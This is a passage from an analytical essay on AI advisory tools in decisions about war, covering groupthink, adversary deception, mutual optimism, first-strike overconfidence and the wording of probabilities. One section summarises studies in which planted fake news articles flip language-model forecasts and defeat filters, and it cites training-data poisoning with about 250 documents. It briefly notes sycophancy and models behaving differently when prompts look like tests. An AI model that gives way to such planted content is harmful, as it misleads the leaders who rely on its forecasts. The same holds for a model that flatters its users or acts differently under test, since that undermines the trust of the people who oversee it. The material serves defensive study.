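AI might also protect leaders from groupthink among their advisers, the tendency of a close-knit group to suppress doubts in order to agree. Advisers may keep quiet to protect their careers or because they fear the leader, and software has neither motive. It can compare an assessment with thousands of documents and suggest explanations that tired staff have overlooked. Friedman's results suggest that this help is worth having, because officials tend to believe whatever claim they are shown. He recommends that analysts consider several hypotheses at once, and a language model can list ten in a few seconds.

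One of his examples also shows the limits of such a list. In 2002 American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, when the tubes were for conventional rockets. A model asked what else the tubes could be used for might well have suggested rockets. But experts at the US Department of Energy had already argued that the tubes were unsuitable for enrichment and probably meant for rockets. The estimate recorded their dissent, yet people gave the rocket explanation too little weight.

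Some experimental evidence supports using AI as a critic. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues gave groups a recommendation from one AI system and had a language model argue against either that recommendation or the group's majority view. They found evidence that arguing against the recommendation could help groups rely on AI more appropriately. The task was civilian and low-stakes, and the benefit concerned how people used AI advice, a narrower problem than groupthink.

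In a study of people, *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that someone who truly disagreed prompted more original thinking than someone assigned to disagree. This is a reason for caution about asking a model to play devil's advocate. A general can easily dismiss the model's objections because it was told to object. Without that instruction, the model may agree with the user, since sycophancy is a known weakness of these systems.

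AI would probably help most where advisers are afraid to speak. Putin couldn't have browbeaten a model as he did his foreign intelligence chief before invading Ukraine, and he might have learned something from a private answer that his officials would not tell him. But his staff, who were afraid to speak, would have chosen the model, written the questions and decided which answers to show him.

Before the Iran war, Trump already had dissenting advice from Gabbard, who was not invited to the final meeting. An AI model is even easier to leave out. A model might have persuaded him if he had trusted it more than he trusted her, but he would then also have been more exposed to its mistakes.

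A wider range of options can help or hurt, depending on what the model adds. In the strike example, a negotiating offer that raised the value of waiting from −10 to 0 would raise the threshold for striking from 80% to 90%. If the staff asked only for military options and the model suggested another 20 ways to attack, the optimizer's curse would make a mistaken strike more likely.

AI could create a new form of groupthink if every ministry uses the same model. In 1967 the CIA's independent analysis tested Israel's estimate because different people had done the work. If the defence ministry, the foreign ministry and the intelligence service all consult one model, a leader may hear three matching assessments and mistake them for three independent opinions. American agencies may have some protection for now because they use different systems, according to a CNN finding cited by Schuler. That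 variety makes it less likely that every agency will make the same error. But CNN also found that the agencies have no single standard for verifying AI output, which makes an error like the one about the ship easier to make.

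## What happens when the adversary hides its strength or uses such tools itself

As far as anyone knows, the false report about the Chinese ship was an honest mistake. A government that expects an attack will try to cause such mistakes, and it controls much of what its rival's sensors can detect. It may also have its own AI decision-support tools, whose forecasts its rival can't see.

### How a watched adversary changes the data

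Fearon gives several reasons why states misrepresent themselves. A state may exaggerate its strength or its willingness to fight so that others leave it alone or make concessions. It may hide its strength because a rival that knew its plans could counter them, or because it wants to strike first. A state may also feign weakness to draw an attack on ground it has chosen.

Napoleon hid his strength from the Russians and Austrians in 1805. In late November he was deep in enemy territory with about 50,000 men nearby, facing more than 80,000. He asked the Tsar for talks, gave up important high ground and left his right wing thinly defended. The Tsar's envoy returned from a meeting with him convinced that the French were afraid. The Russian general Kutuzov wanted to wait for reinforcements, but the Tsar's younger advisers wanted to attack before Napoleon could get away. Napoleon had meanwhile called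 in two more corps, which brought his army to about 70,000. When the allies attacked his right at Austerlitz on 2 December, he seized the heights they had just left and split their army, which lost about a third of its men.

The allies correctly saw that the right wing was thin, but they were wrong about the reserves and about why the wing was thin. A tool that had counted every visible French soldier could have made the same error.

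The possibility of deception also changes how much analysts can infer from a sign of weakness, even a genuine one. Suppose analysts estimate a 30% chance that a rival's air defences are short of missiles. In past data, launch sites looked empty in 80% of real shortages and 10% of the time otherwise, so a picture of empty sites raises the chance to 77%. But if a well-stocked rival stages a shortage half the time, and staged shortages look the same as real ones, the sites will look empty 45% of the time when there is no shortage, and the picture raises the chance only to 43%. If a rival also hides real shortages, so that its sites look empty in only 40% of them, the picture lowers the chance to 28%, which makes empty sites weak evidence that the rival has plenty of missiles.

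The tool's past record wouldn't reveal that the rival had started hiding its strength if the data came from years when the rival had no reason to hide it.

### How planted text misleads language models

Faking a news report is easier than faking an empty launch site. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested how a single false article affects AI forecasts of share prices, sports, politics and economic data. When a model was given the article, 82% of the share-price forecasts that had pointed the other way switched to the article's side. Across the other topics, 74% of such forecasts switched, and on politics alone 88% did. A genuine article in the same position changed forecasts only about a third as often. On yes/no questions, a forecast counted as switched if it crossed 50%, so some of these changes may have been small.

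The systems that searched most thoroughly were the most exposed to the false article. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two of the leading systems on ForecastBench, the AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok system, from their published descriptions. They then added the false article to the news archive that the systems searched. On share questions, both systems found the article in about 90% of runs, compared with 17% for a system that searched once. On political questions, 63% of the AIA Forecaster's opposing forecasts and 74% of the Grok system's switched sides.

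The models couldn't reliably tell false reports from true ones. Shown one passage at a time, they flagged 98% of the fabrications as false, but also 46% of the genuine news. The AIA Forecaster includes a supervising model that reviews the other forecasts. In its written reasoning, this model noted the article's weak sourcing in 29% of runs, but it replaced the average forecast in only 10 of 300. Caveats can evidently be lost inside the software, as well as when an analyst's work is condensed into a slide.

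A good average record doesn't rule out this kind of interference. The forecasts became more accurate when the planted article happened to support the correct outcome and less accurate when it didn't, so overall accuracy barely changed. When Zhang and Stadie planted two false articles that contradicted each other, the models didn't become cautious and tended to give a confident forecast that agreed with one of them.

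In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) measured how planted false articles change probability estimates, using small models far weaker than the leading ones. Five planted articles per question worsened the best forecaster's Brier score from 0.18 to 0.37, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. In one case, the estimated chance that a cryptocurrency company would become insolvent rose from 15% to 95%. The model's reasoning described the false reports as "recent confirmed developments" and discounted the base rate. Attributing the articles to a major news agency rather than an obscure blog made no difference.

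False evidence can also make a model's advice riskier, which is what an adversary that feigns weakness wants. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Facade of Truth* that fabricated evidence nearly doubled the average credibility score that models gave to false claims. In 29% of cases, it turned cautious advice, such as waiting for confirmation, into riskier advice, such as acting immediately.

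Asking a model to rate a report's trustworthiness is only a partial safeguard. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, had five models rate false notices about payments, passwords and schedules, then asked the models to act on them. Even after just rating a notice untrustworthy, the models took the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. A warning about false information cut one model's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but also cut its correct responses to genuine notices from 89% to 48%.

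Filtering has a similar drawback. Zhang and Stadie tried two defences, and each stopped the single article but failed against a slightly more elaborate attack. Using both worked better, but discarded 39% of the genuine news and changed 29% of decisions when there was no attack. A staff that filters this heavily might discard the true report that the rival's missiles have arrived.

An adversary might also tamper with a model's training data before anyone uses the model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 planted documents were enough to compromise models of every size tested, though even the largest was much smaller than today's leading models.

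Most of these experiments used public news or invented notices, and it is harder to plant false information in secret intelligence. But Curveball's fabricated story appeared in almost 100 secret reports, and the chatbot in the Chinese ship incident combined classified intercepts with public sources, which anyone can add to.

### When both sides expect to win

Two rivals with AI advisers can also mislead themselves even when neither deceives the other. The historian Geoffrey Blainey, whom Fearon quotes, argued that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". In one form of this disagreement, which scholars call mutual optimism, each side expects to do well in a war, so neither will offer the other enough to avoid one.

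In Fearon's illustration, two rivals can either agree on how to split $100 or fight for all of it at a cost of $20 each. If each has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each of them. Any split that gives both more than $30 is better than fighting, which leaves a $40 range of possible deals.

Suppose one government's AI adviser estimates that it has a 70% chance of victory, and its rival's adviser estimates 60% for the rival. The two chances can't add up to more than 100%, so at least one estimate is too high. If the true odds are 55 to 45, both estimates are 15 points too high. If the first government's estimate is right, the rival's true chance is 30%, half of what its adviser estimated.

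| Estimated chances of victory | Cost of war to each side | Least the first side will accept | Least the rival will accept | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | $20 | $30 | $30 | $40 |
| 70% and 60% | $20 | $50 | $40 | $10 |
| 70% and 60% | $10 | $60 | $50 | None |

The room for a deal is the combined cost of war minus the amount by which the two estimates exceed 100%, here $30. In the second row a deal is still possible, but only if it gives the first side between $50 and $60. In the third row no deal is possible, because the two sides together demand $110 of a $100 prize. When leaders expect a short, cheap war, less optimism about winning can therefore be enough to rule out a settlement.

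Both advisers could be too optimistic even if neither is biased. Because of the optimizer's curse, a tool that picked the best of 20 equally good plans overestimated that plan's chance of success by about 22 points. If two evenly matched rivals both used such a tool, each would expect a 72% chance of victory and hold out for $52, and the $40 of room for a deal in the first row would disappear.

The 1904 war between Russia and Japan came close to this pattern. Japan's chief of staff gave his side an even chance, while Russian leaders were almost certain of victory, so the two estimates added up to nearly 150%. In the 1903 negotiations, Russia made no serious concessions over Korea or Manchuria because its leaders didn't believe Japan would dare to attack. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces than Russia had about Japan's, and it knew how far a decade of reform had improved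 its own army. A historian cited by Fearon suspects that Japan had a deliberate policy of concealment.

Most European observers underestimated Japan, as Russia did, so software trained on published opinion would probably have confirmed Russia's view. Japan was willing to compromise and might have got better terms if the Russians had known how strong it was. But the Russians had no reason to believe unsupported claims of strength, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan would have been less likely to work.

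It is hard to say how many wars began this way. Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War* points out that researchers often have to infer leaders' optimism after a war, and may infer it wrongly. Some game theorists doubt that mutual optimism could lead fully rational governments to fight, because a rival's willingness to fight suggests it knows something the other side doesn't. A leader who was given an estimate of 70% and then saw the rival refuse to back down should lower the estimate, but might be less willing to do so if a machine had produced such a precise figure.

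### Could better forecasts prevent wars?

AI might instead bring the two estimates closer. Fearon cites the game theorist John Harsanyi's argument that fully rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. Governments therefore disagree either because they hold different secrets or because they reason imperfectly about something as complicated as war. Good software could reduce the second kind of disagreement. If it led both sides to agree that one had a 58% chance of winning and the other 42%, the full $40 of bargaining room would return.

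The two sides could avoid a war even if they both believed the same wrong forecast. If both put the odds at 70 to 30 in the first side's favour, the first would accept no less than $50 and the second no less than $10, leaving $40 to bargain over. The deal would favour the first side more than its true strength justified.

This would require much more openness than states usually allow. The most important facts are often secret, and a state that shared them to correct its rival's forecast could lose the advantage they gave it, as Japan would have in 1904. Each government would also need to know what the other's system had forecast and have reason to believe it, although both would gain from publishing an inflated figure.

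For rivals to agree on their odds, the systems would also have to give the same answer whoever was asking. A model's estimate can shift with the wording of the question, so two rivals who each asked the same model about their own chances of victory could both come away too optimistic.

States that agree about their relative strength could still go to war for other reasons. Fearon disputes Blainey's view that states rarely fight unless they disagree about their relative power, because a government can also misjudge how much its rival cares about the issue. The commitment problem also arises even when both sides agree that one of them is about to become stronger. If both sides share a forecast that a window of opportunity will close in spring, a preventive strike could become more tempting, because the attacker would no longer doubt that its rival will recover.

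### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Two governments that would both prefer peace may still fight if whoever attacks first has an advantage. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether their fear of each other could grow until one of them struck. The paper became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), where he compares the problem to meeting an armed burglar at night. Both the householder and the burglar would prefer that the burglar just leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

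In Schelling's simplest model, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth *h*, suffering one is worth −*h*, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. Let *P* be the chance that the other side will attack although it would do better not to, perhaps by mistake. Waiting is worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph* on average, while attacking is worth (1 − *P*)*h*. Waiting is better when

*P* < 1 − *h*.

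If *h* is 0.5, a government should wait unless it sees at least a 50% chance of being attacked. If AI makes a surprise attack look more effective and *h* rises to 0.9, a 10% chance is enough to justify striking first.

AI can also raise *P*. A government may believe that its rival's software rates the government's forces as easy to destroy. Even if the government knows that this rating is wrong, it has to consider that the rival's leaders may trust the rating and attack. The government then has a reason to launch a preemptive strike, although its forces were never vulnerable. RYAN tried to measure how vulnerable the Soviet Union was to its enemy, and a modern equivalent would also have to guess how vulnerable the country appeared in the enemy's software.

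Schelling found that worrying about the other side's worries adds no risk of attack if both sides are rational and know each other's *P*. Either the original risk is high enough to make someone attack, or nobody does. However, each side's fear can increase the other's when governments rely on imperfect warning systems. Such a system may miss a real attack or mistake a seagull for an aircraft, and making it more sensitive reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms. A more fearful government will accept more false alarms, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake, and a rival that notices this will accept more false alarms too.

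For example, suppose each side starts with a 1% risk of attacking by mistake and adds half the risk it sees in the other. Both end up at 2%. If each adds nine-tenths, they end up at 10%, and if each adds all of it, the risk keeps growing. A more accurate warning system could slow this down by reducing both kinds of error, so AI might help as well as harm.

Schelling also concluded that a government can gain by improving its enemy's warning system or visibly limiting its own ability to attack by surprise. He compared this to two business partners who don't trust each other and each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

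### Overconfidence about destroying nuclear forces

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack, known as second-strike capability. A first strike against nuclear forces aims to destroy them before the enemy can use them. Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, argues that AI could make leaders overconfident that such a strike would work, especially in a crisis. AI may help find weaknesses in an enemy's nuclear forces, but leaders could overestimate those weaknesses. Calabria adds that a more capable system might make fewer routine errors but mislead people more convincingly when it was wrong. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, also warn that current systems could amplify leaders' blind spots and speed up escalation.

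A small error about each weapon can become a large error about the whole strike. Suppose a rival has ten mobile missile launchers, and an attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker has a 60% chance of destroying all ten. If a tool overestimates the chance for each launcher as 99%, the chance for all ten appears to be 90%. That exceeds the 80% threshold used earlier, though that threshold is surely far too low for a nuclear war. With 100 launchers, the true chance of destroying them all would be 0.6%, and the tool's estimate would still be only 37%. A large arsenal therefore protects its owner even from an enemy whose software overstates the chance of success, while a small one may not.

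Horowitz (2026) sets out both sides of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. On one side, drones and image-recognition software could help track mobile launchers, and undersea sensor networks could help track submarines. A state that feared losing its ability to retaliate might then feel pressure to strike first.

But Horowitz thinks the physical obstacles are considerable. A launcher will have moved by the time a weapon arrives, so an attacker would have to follow every launcher across a large country at once while the enemy tried to hide them. Tracking submarines would take an enormous number of sensors, and underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly. Armed forces also test their systems and want to keep control of their nuclear weapons, which makes them cautious about AI.

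These obstacles make a successful first strike unlikely, but they don't fully answer Calabria, who worries about what leaders believe. They deter only a leader who knows about them and gives them more weight than a tool's estimate. Horowitz accepts part of this concern. He expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and eventually about as much as it deserves. He considers the first stage the most dangerous. He also says there isn't yet enough evidence to show how AI affects nuclear stability, so both arguments are largely theoretical.

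Horowitz expects states that are confident they could retaliate to take fewer risks with AI. States that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted to automate parts of their nuclear forces. An overconfident tool would also be most likely to rate these states' small arsenals as destroyable. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The agreement does not cover the rivals with the smallest arsenals, and a human who controls the weapons can still order a strike because of a bad forecast.

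## How an advisory model should state its uncertainty, and how to check it

An adviser can have a sound estimate and still mislead a leader by wording it badly. Intelligence agencies have worked on this problem since the 1950s, and much of what they learned applies to a language model.

### Estimative words and probability bands

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a senior State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official and his staff had assumed the odds were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

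Kent drew up a table that gave each phrase a fixed range of probabilities. He began with eleven phrases but decided that the evidence behind most estimates couldn't support such fine distinctions, so he settled on five. "Probable", for example, meant about 75%, give or take 12 percentage points. He reserved "possible", with no adjective attached, for important events whose odds analysts had no basis for estimating.

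Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets", resisted the table. They argued that many readers would miss a precise meaning no matter how carefully an analyst expressed it, and Kent conceded the point. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey in the same issue of the CIA's journal, found general agreement about "probable" and much disagreement about other terms.

American agencies now share a scale, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015).

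| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale would have prevented the confusion of 1951, but its bands are too wide for a window assessment. Suppose analysts call each of the four claims "very likely". If the claims are independent, the chance that all four are true could be anywhere from 41% (0.80⁴), which is "unlikely" on the same scale, to 81% (0.95⁴), which is "very likely".

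ICD 203 also separates the probability of an event from analytic confidence, which reflects the quality of the evidence behind the estimate. It bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. "We have high confidence that an attack is likely" could mean that the attack is nearly certain, or that good evidence puts its chance at 60%.

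Separating likelihood from confidence hasn't worked well in practice. A National Intelligence University paper (2024), written in about 2019, reports that agencies disagreed about what earns a "high" confidence rating and that analysts seemed to rate most of their products "moderate". It raises the question of whether to abandon confidence levels altogether. As an example of a nonsensical combination, it gives a forecast that one country will "almost certainly" invade another, held with low confidence.

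A similar combination came up in 2007. Michael Hayden, the CIA director, told President Bush that a site called al-Kibar was part of a Syrian nuclear weapons programme, adding "Of course it is". But his analysts couldn't find the other facilities such a programme would need, so he could offer the judgement only with low confidence. Bush decided not to strike, and Israel destroyed the site later that year.

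*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser 2017) uses the search for Osama bin Laden to argue that a single confidence level hides three separate things: how reliable the evidence is, how much reasonable analysts disagree, and how much new information could change the estimate. The last matters most to a leader deciding whether to wait. In 2010 President Obama delayed acting on reports that bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan, because analysts still had ways to learn more. By the spring of 2011 they had run out of practical ways to do that. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that bin Laden was there at 95%, and the agency's deputy director put it at 60%. Waiting longer would not have settled their disagreement, and Obama ordered the raid.

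Friedman and Zeckhauser also tested whether officials use these distinctions. They gave 223 officials short scenarios, such as a hostage rescue, and varied what the analysts reported. Officials' willingness to delay averaged 5.2 on a seven-point scale when analysts agreed but thought further study could change their estimate substantially. It averaged 4.3 when analysts agreed and expected to learn little more. If a model only labels its evidence "moderate", the leader doesn't learn whether waiting would help.

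### Numbers and false precision

Many analysts object to percentages because they suggest more rigour than a subjective judgement deserves. The US Defense Intelligence Agency tried them anyway in January 1976. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) recounts that the agency's director thought analysts should be able to give percentages as weather forecasters do. Selected reports gave a percentage for each judgement and a letter from A to C for confidence in the sources. The agency then surveyed 750 readers. Most of the 128 who replied liked the percentages, but few liked the letters.

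The agency kept the percentages for at least another year. The officials who had pushed for them then left, and some analysts warned that readers would see more precision than a hunch could support. One analyst also blamed poor training and the agency's failure to track how often its judgements were right. By 2015 the agency was telling its analysts not to use percentages.

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) was the first direct test of the objection that numbers create an illusion of rigour, which should make people more willing to act and less willing to wait. It reports two experiments with 407 officials. In one, officials read about a proposed operation with its risks given either in words or in percentages. Among one group of 199 officials, percentages lowered average support for a hostage rescue from 5.3 to 4.5 on a seven-point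 scale and raised willingness to wait from 3.1 to 4.1. Among the other 208, percentages made no clear difference to overall support.

The numbers may simply have sounded like worse news. One version of the hostage scenario said the raid was "unlikely" to kill or wound civilians, and the other put the chance at 35%. Research cited in the same paper found that people typically take "unlikely" to mean about 16%. Numbers also let readers combine probabilities. A 65% chance that the hostages are in the building and an 80% chance of rescuing them if they are there give a 52% chance of success, which is hard to work out from "likely" and "very likely". In both respects, the officials who saw numbers understood more accurately what the analysts meant.

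The other experiment found that when officials made their own estimates about world affairs, those who used numbers had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used words, because they chose extreme values more often. The problem was concentrated among the weakest estimators, and the better half of the group showed no significant difference. Training may therefore fix it, and *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* found that even two minutes of training helped.

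Precise probabilities can carry information that verbal bands lose. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament into verbal bands like those that intelligence agencies use. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. Two of the researchers told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the best forecasters lost the most from rounding and that precision helped especially with very rare events. The ODNI scale loses this precision because "remote" covers both a 1% and a 5% risk of nuclear retaliation.

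But those forecasters had practice and received scores. If a model has no record on questions about strikes, there is no evidence that its 72% means anything different from 65%. It should still give a number, because a leader can compare a number with a threshold and staff can later score it. But it should round the number and give a range. It can add a word such as "likely" for readers who prefer one. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) found that people understood such words better when researchers had set the range of probabilities for each word by studying how people use it.

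### Rewriting an overconfident assessment

Suppose a planning tool gives a government this assessment of a fictional rival, Arden:

> Multiple sources confirm that Arden's air defences are critically short of missiles. The shortage will end when factory deliveries resume in June. A strike on Arden's missile plants before then is very likely to succeed, and Arden is unlikely to risk a wider war. This opportunity may not come again.

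A calibrated assessment of the same evidence could read:

> A strike on Arden's missile plants has about a 40% chance of destroying them and bringing a response the government could bear. The figure would be about 25% without one key informant, and about 50% if new evidence supported him. The chance that Arden's air defences are short of missiles is 65%. If they are, there is an 80% chance that the shortage will end by June and an 80% chance that a strike before then would destroy the plants. If it did, there is a 75% chance that Arden's response would be bearable. The chance that all four judgements are right is about 30%. Arden was this short of missiles in six of the past 20 quarters, but there is no reliable count of how often strikes like this one have worked. Five reports describe a shortage now, but four come from one informant, and the fifth is a satellite image of empty launch sites,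 which Arden could have staged. The strongest case against a strike is that Arden has hidden its missiles to invite one. It emptied the same sites before an exercise two years ago and refilled them within days. Satellite passes and a port inspection are due within a month. They have a 60% chance of raising the estimate of a shortage to about 85%, and a 40% chance of cutting it to about 35%. There is a 10% chance that the shortage will end during that month. Arden's ally might join the war, but the evidence does not support odds on that, so all these figures assume that it would stay out.

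The new version is more than five times as long, which is a drawback because staff will shorten it. It therefore opens with the most important number and the fact most likely to change that number. A leader who receives only the opening paragraph will still learn of the reliance on one informant.

The opening figure, 42%, is higher than the 30% chance that all four claims are true, because a strike can work whether or not the shortage would have ended by June. Multiplying the other three probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 39%. The strike might also work if there is no shortage. If it has an 8% chance of working in that case, this adds 0.35 × 8%, or about 3 points, for a total of 42%. The date the shortage ends belongs in W, the value of waiting. The 30% figure is still useful for judging the original assessment, which made all four claims.

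Arden was short of missiles in 30% of past quarters. Stating this base rate lets the reader see that the informant alone raised the estimate to 65%. There is no such count for strikes, and the model should state that instead of inventing a figure, as the model trained by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did when it had no reliability rate.

The forecast for the coming month has to average out to today's estimate: 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 35% = 65%. A model that gives 65% now but forecasts 85% next month whatever happens is inconsistent, because its current estimate should already be most of the way to 85%. Even good news after a month's delay would raise the strike's chance of working to only about 52%, far below the 80% threshold in the earlier example, so a leader with the values in that example should wait whatever the inspectors find. The findings could change the choice only for a leader who valued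 waiting at less than about −38.

The case against a strike needs evidence that somebody can check. An analyst can look up a claim about an exercise held two years ago, for example, but a general statement such as "intelligence is always uncertain" doesn't help anyone. The list of evidence expected to arrive is also useful because analysts can check it. ODNI's standard already requires analysts to consider plausible alternatives and, where appropriate, to name indicators that would change their judgement.

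### When a model should decline to give odds

Kent thought that analysts sometimes have no basis for odds and should then write "possible" without giving a number. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser argue that a subjective probability always has a coherent meaning, however thin the evidence. They have a good point, because a leader who receives no number will supply one, probably without noticing. But a made-up 50% can do more harm than no number, since someone will multiply it by other figures.

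Staff could test whether the model's estimate is stable by asking about Arden's ally in ten different wordings and with several reasonable choices of comparable past cases. If the answers run from 10% to 80%, the model should report that range or decline to give a number, and explain what information is missing. It can still show how much the ally's entry would matter. If entry would make the strike fail, a 25% chance of it would cut the strike's chance of success from 42% to about 31%. In this case, the possibility of entry can only strengthen the argument for waiting, so the leader can decide without knowing how likely it is.

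The model should also decline to judge whether a strike is "worth it", because that depends on how much the leader values success, failure and peace. A model that supplies those values is choosing policy. The advisory model should also refuse to estimate the chance of "success" until someone has defined the word, because an air force might count destroying four plants out of five as a success while a prime minister counts it as a failure.

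### Which wording changes what people do

A well-worded estimate helps only if it changes how people act. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. They seem to have improved because they followed fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

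This creates a dilemma for designers, because "I'm not sure" makes a program sound like a human colleague. In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, the policy report of an Australian National University project on AI and the decision to go to war, Toni Erskine recommends that developers avoid making decision-support systems seem human, so that nobody mistakes them for responsible agents. The experiment didn't compare that wording with a percentage or a note about the sources, either of which might work as well without making the program seem human.

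Hedges help most when they distinguish good answers from bad ones. Mark Steyvers and colleagues rewrote a model's explanations so that the wording matched the model's internal confidence. People then judged the model's reliability more accurately and got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 75 right. It hedges on 20 of the 25 wrong answers and on 15 of the 75 right ones. Officers who ignore every hedged answer will avoid 80% of the errors and lose 20% of the good advice. If the model hedged on all 100 answers, officers couldn't use the hedges to tell which answers were more likely to be wrong. Erskine also recommends building in warnings that remind users of a system's limits. These may teach new users something, but officers can't tell from a warning on every screen which answer to check.

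Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues gave 199 people a task about the nutritional content of meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer, some had to wait for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so staff in a busy headquarters would be tempted to switch such a feature off. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy demanding thought.

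Deciding first can also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the tool's findings were less likely to agree with the tool, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer first didn't make them slower.

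That result matters for window assessments because the first judgement may be the overconfident one. A general who writes "85%" and then reads the model's 40% might defend the 85%. A safer procedure would probably be for several advisers to each write down an estimate in private, read the model's assessment, and explain in writing any difference of more than, say, 15 points. Nobody seems to have tested this procedure on decisions about war, and the experiments on hedging and on deciding first all used tasks with known answers and low stakes.

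### When caution hides a threat

A model can also hedge too much. Suppose a government loses 55 units if it mobilises and 100 if it is attacked unprepared. For simplicity, assume an attack after mobilisation adds no further loss. The government should then mobilise if an attack is more than 55% likely. If the true chance is 80% but the model reports 50%, the government stays unprepared and loses 80 units on average instead of 55. The extra loss of 25 units is slightly larger than the 20 units lost in the earlier example, when advisers overstated a strike's chance of success.

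ODNI's standard requires analysts not to avoid difficult judgements "in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". Kent warned that a reader who has met many trivial "possibles" may overlook the one that matters. Developers encourage a model to avoid difficult judgements if they penalise it for confident errors but never for vague answers. The Brier score avoids this problem, because a forecaster who says 50% about something that is 90% likely gets a worse average score (0.25) than one who says 90% (0.09).

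Leaders should be cautious about strikes because a strike can't be undone, but they should apply that caution when they set their threshold for acting, and developers should not build it into the model's estimates. A leader who wants a margin of safety can require a 90% chance of success instead of 80%. If the developers have also lowered the model's estimates, the leader is applying two margins and knows about only one. The same software may also have to estimate whether an enemy is about to attack, and underestimating that probability would be dangerous.

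### Correcting a model with its own record

A careful-looking assessment can still contain bad numbers. If a model has made enough forecasts that staff can score, they can correct its overconfidence with a formula. A common method converts each probability into odds and raises the odds to a power:

adjusted odds = (stated odds)ᵇ

Staff choose the *b* that would have given the best scores on past forecasts, then check it on forecasts they didn't use to choose it. An overconfident model needs a *b* below 1. If *b* is 0.5, a stated 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes odds of 3 to 1, or 75%, and a stated 94% becomes about 80%. An underconfident model needs a *b* above 1. The AIA Forecaster makes this kind of correction when it moves its forecasts away from 50%.

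The correction is more reliable when the past questions closely resemble the new one. A *b* fitted to questions about factory deliveries may be wrong for questions about an enemy's resolve, and a *b* fitted to last year's model may be wrong for its replacement. Staff should also distrust a *b* fitted to only a few cases. Suppose a model says 90% when it is right only 75% of the time, and staff reject any model whose record is so poor that a well-calibrated model would do as badly or worse less than 5% of the time. They would catch this model only about 59% of the time with 20 forecasts, but about 99% of the time with 100.

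### Testing the answer from several directions

The easiest check that doesn't need a track record is to ask the model, in a separate conversation, for the chance that the strike will fail. In the earlier example, a model gave a 75% chance of success and a 45% chance of failure. The second answer implies a 55% chance of success, 20 points below the first. Averaging the two to get 65% helps a little, but the gap is more useful because it shows that the model's estimate depends heavily on how staff word the question.

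The same method could test whether urgency makes a model overconfident, which the wargame studies left open. A deadline may be a good reason to strike sooner, but it can't change the chance that a strike today would work. Testers could give a model the same scenario with and without the sentence "this opportunity will close in April" and ask only how likely a strike today is to work. If its answers typically vary by about 10 percentage points from run to run, 50 runs of each version would usually be enough to detect a shift of 6 points. Testers should repeat this on many scenarios and write the prompts as a real staff would, since models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Consistently higher estimates with the deadline would be direct evidence that urgency makes the model overconfident.

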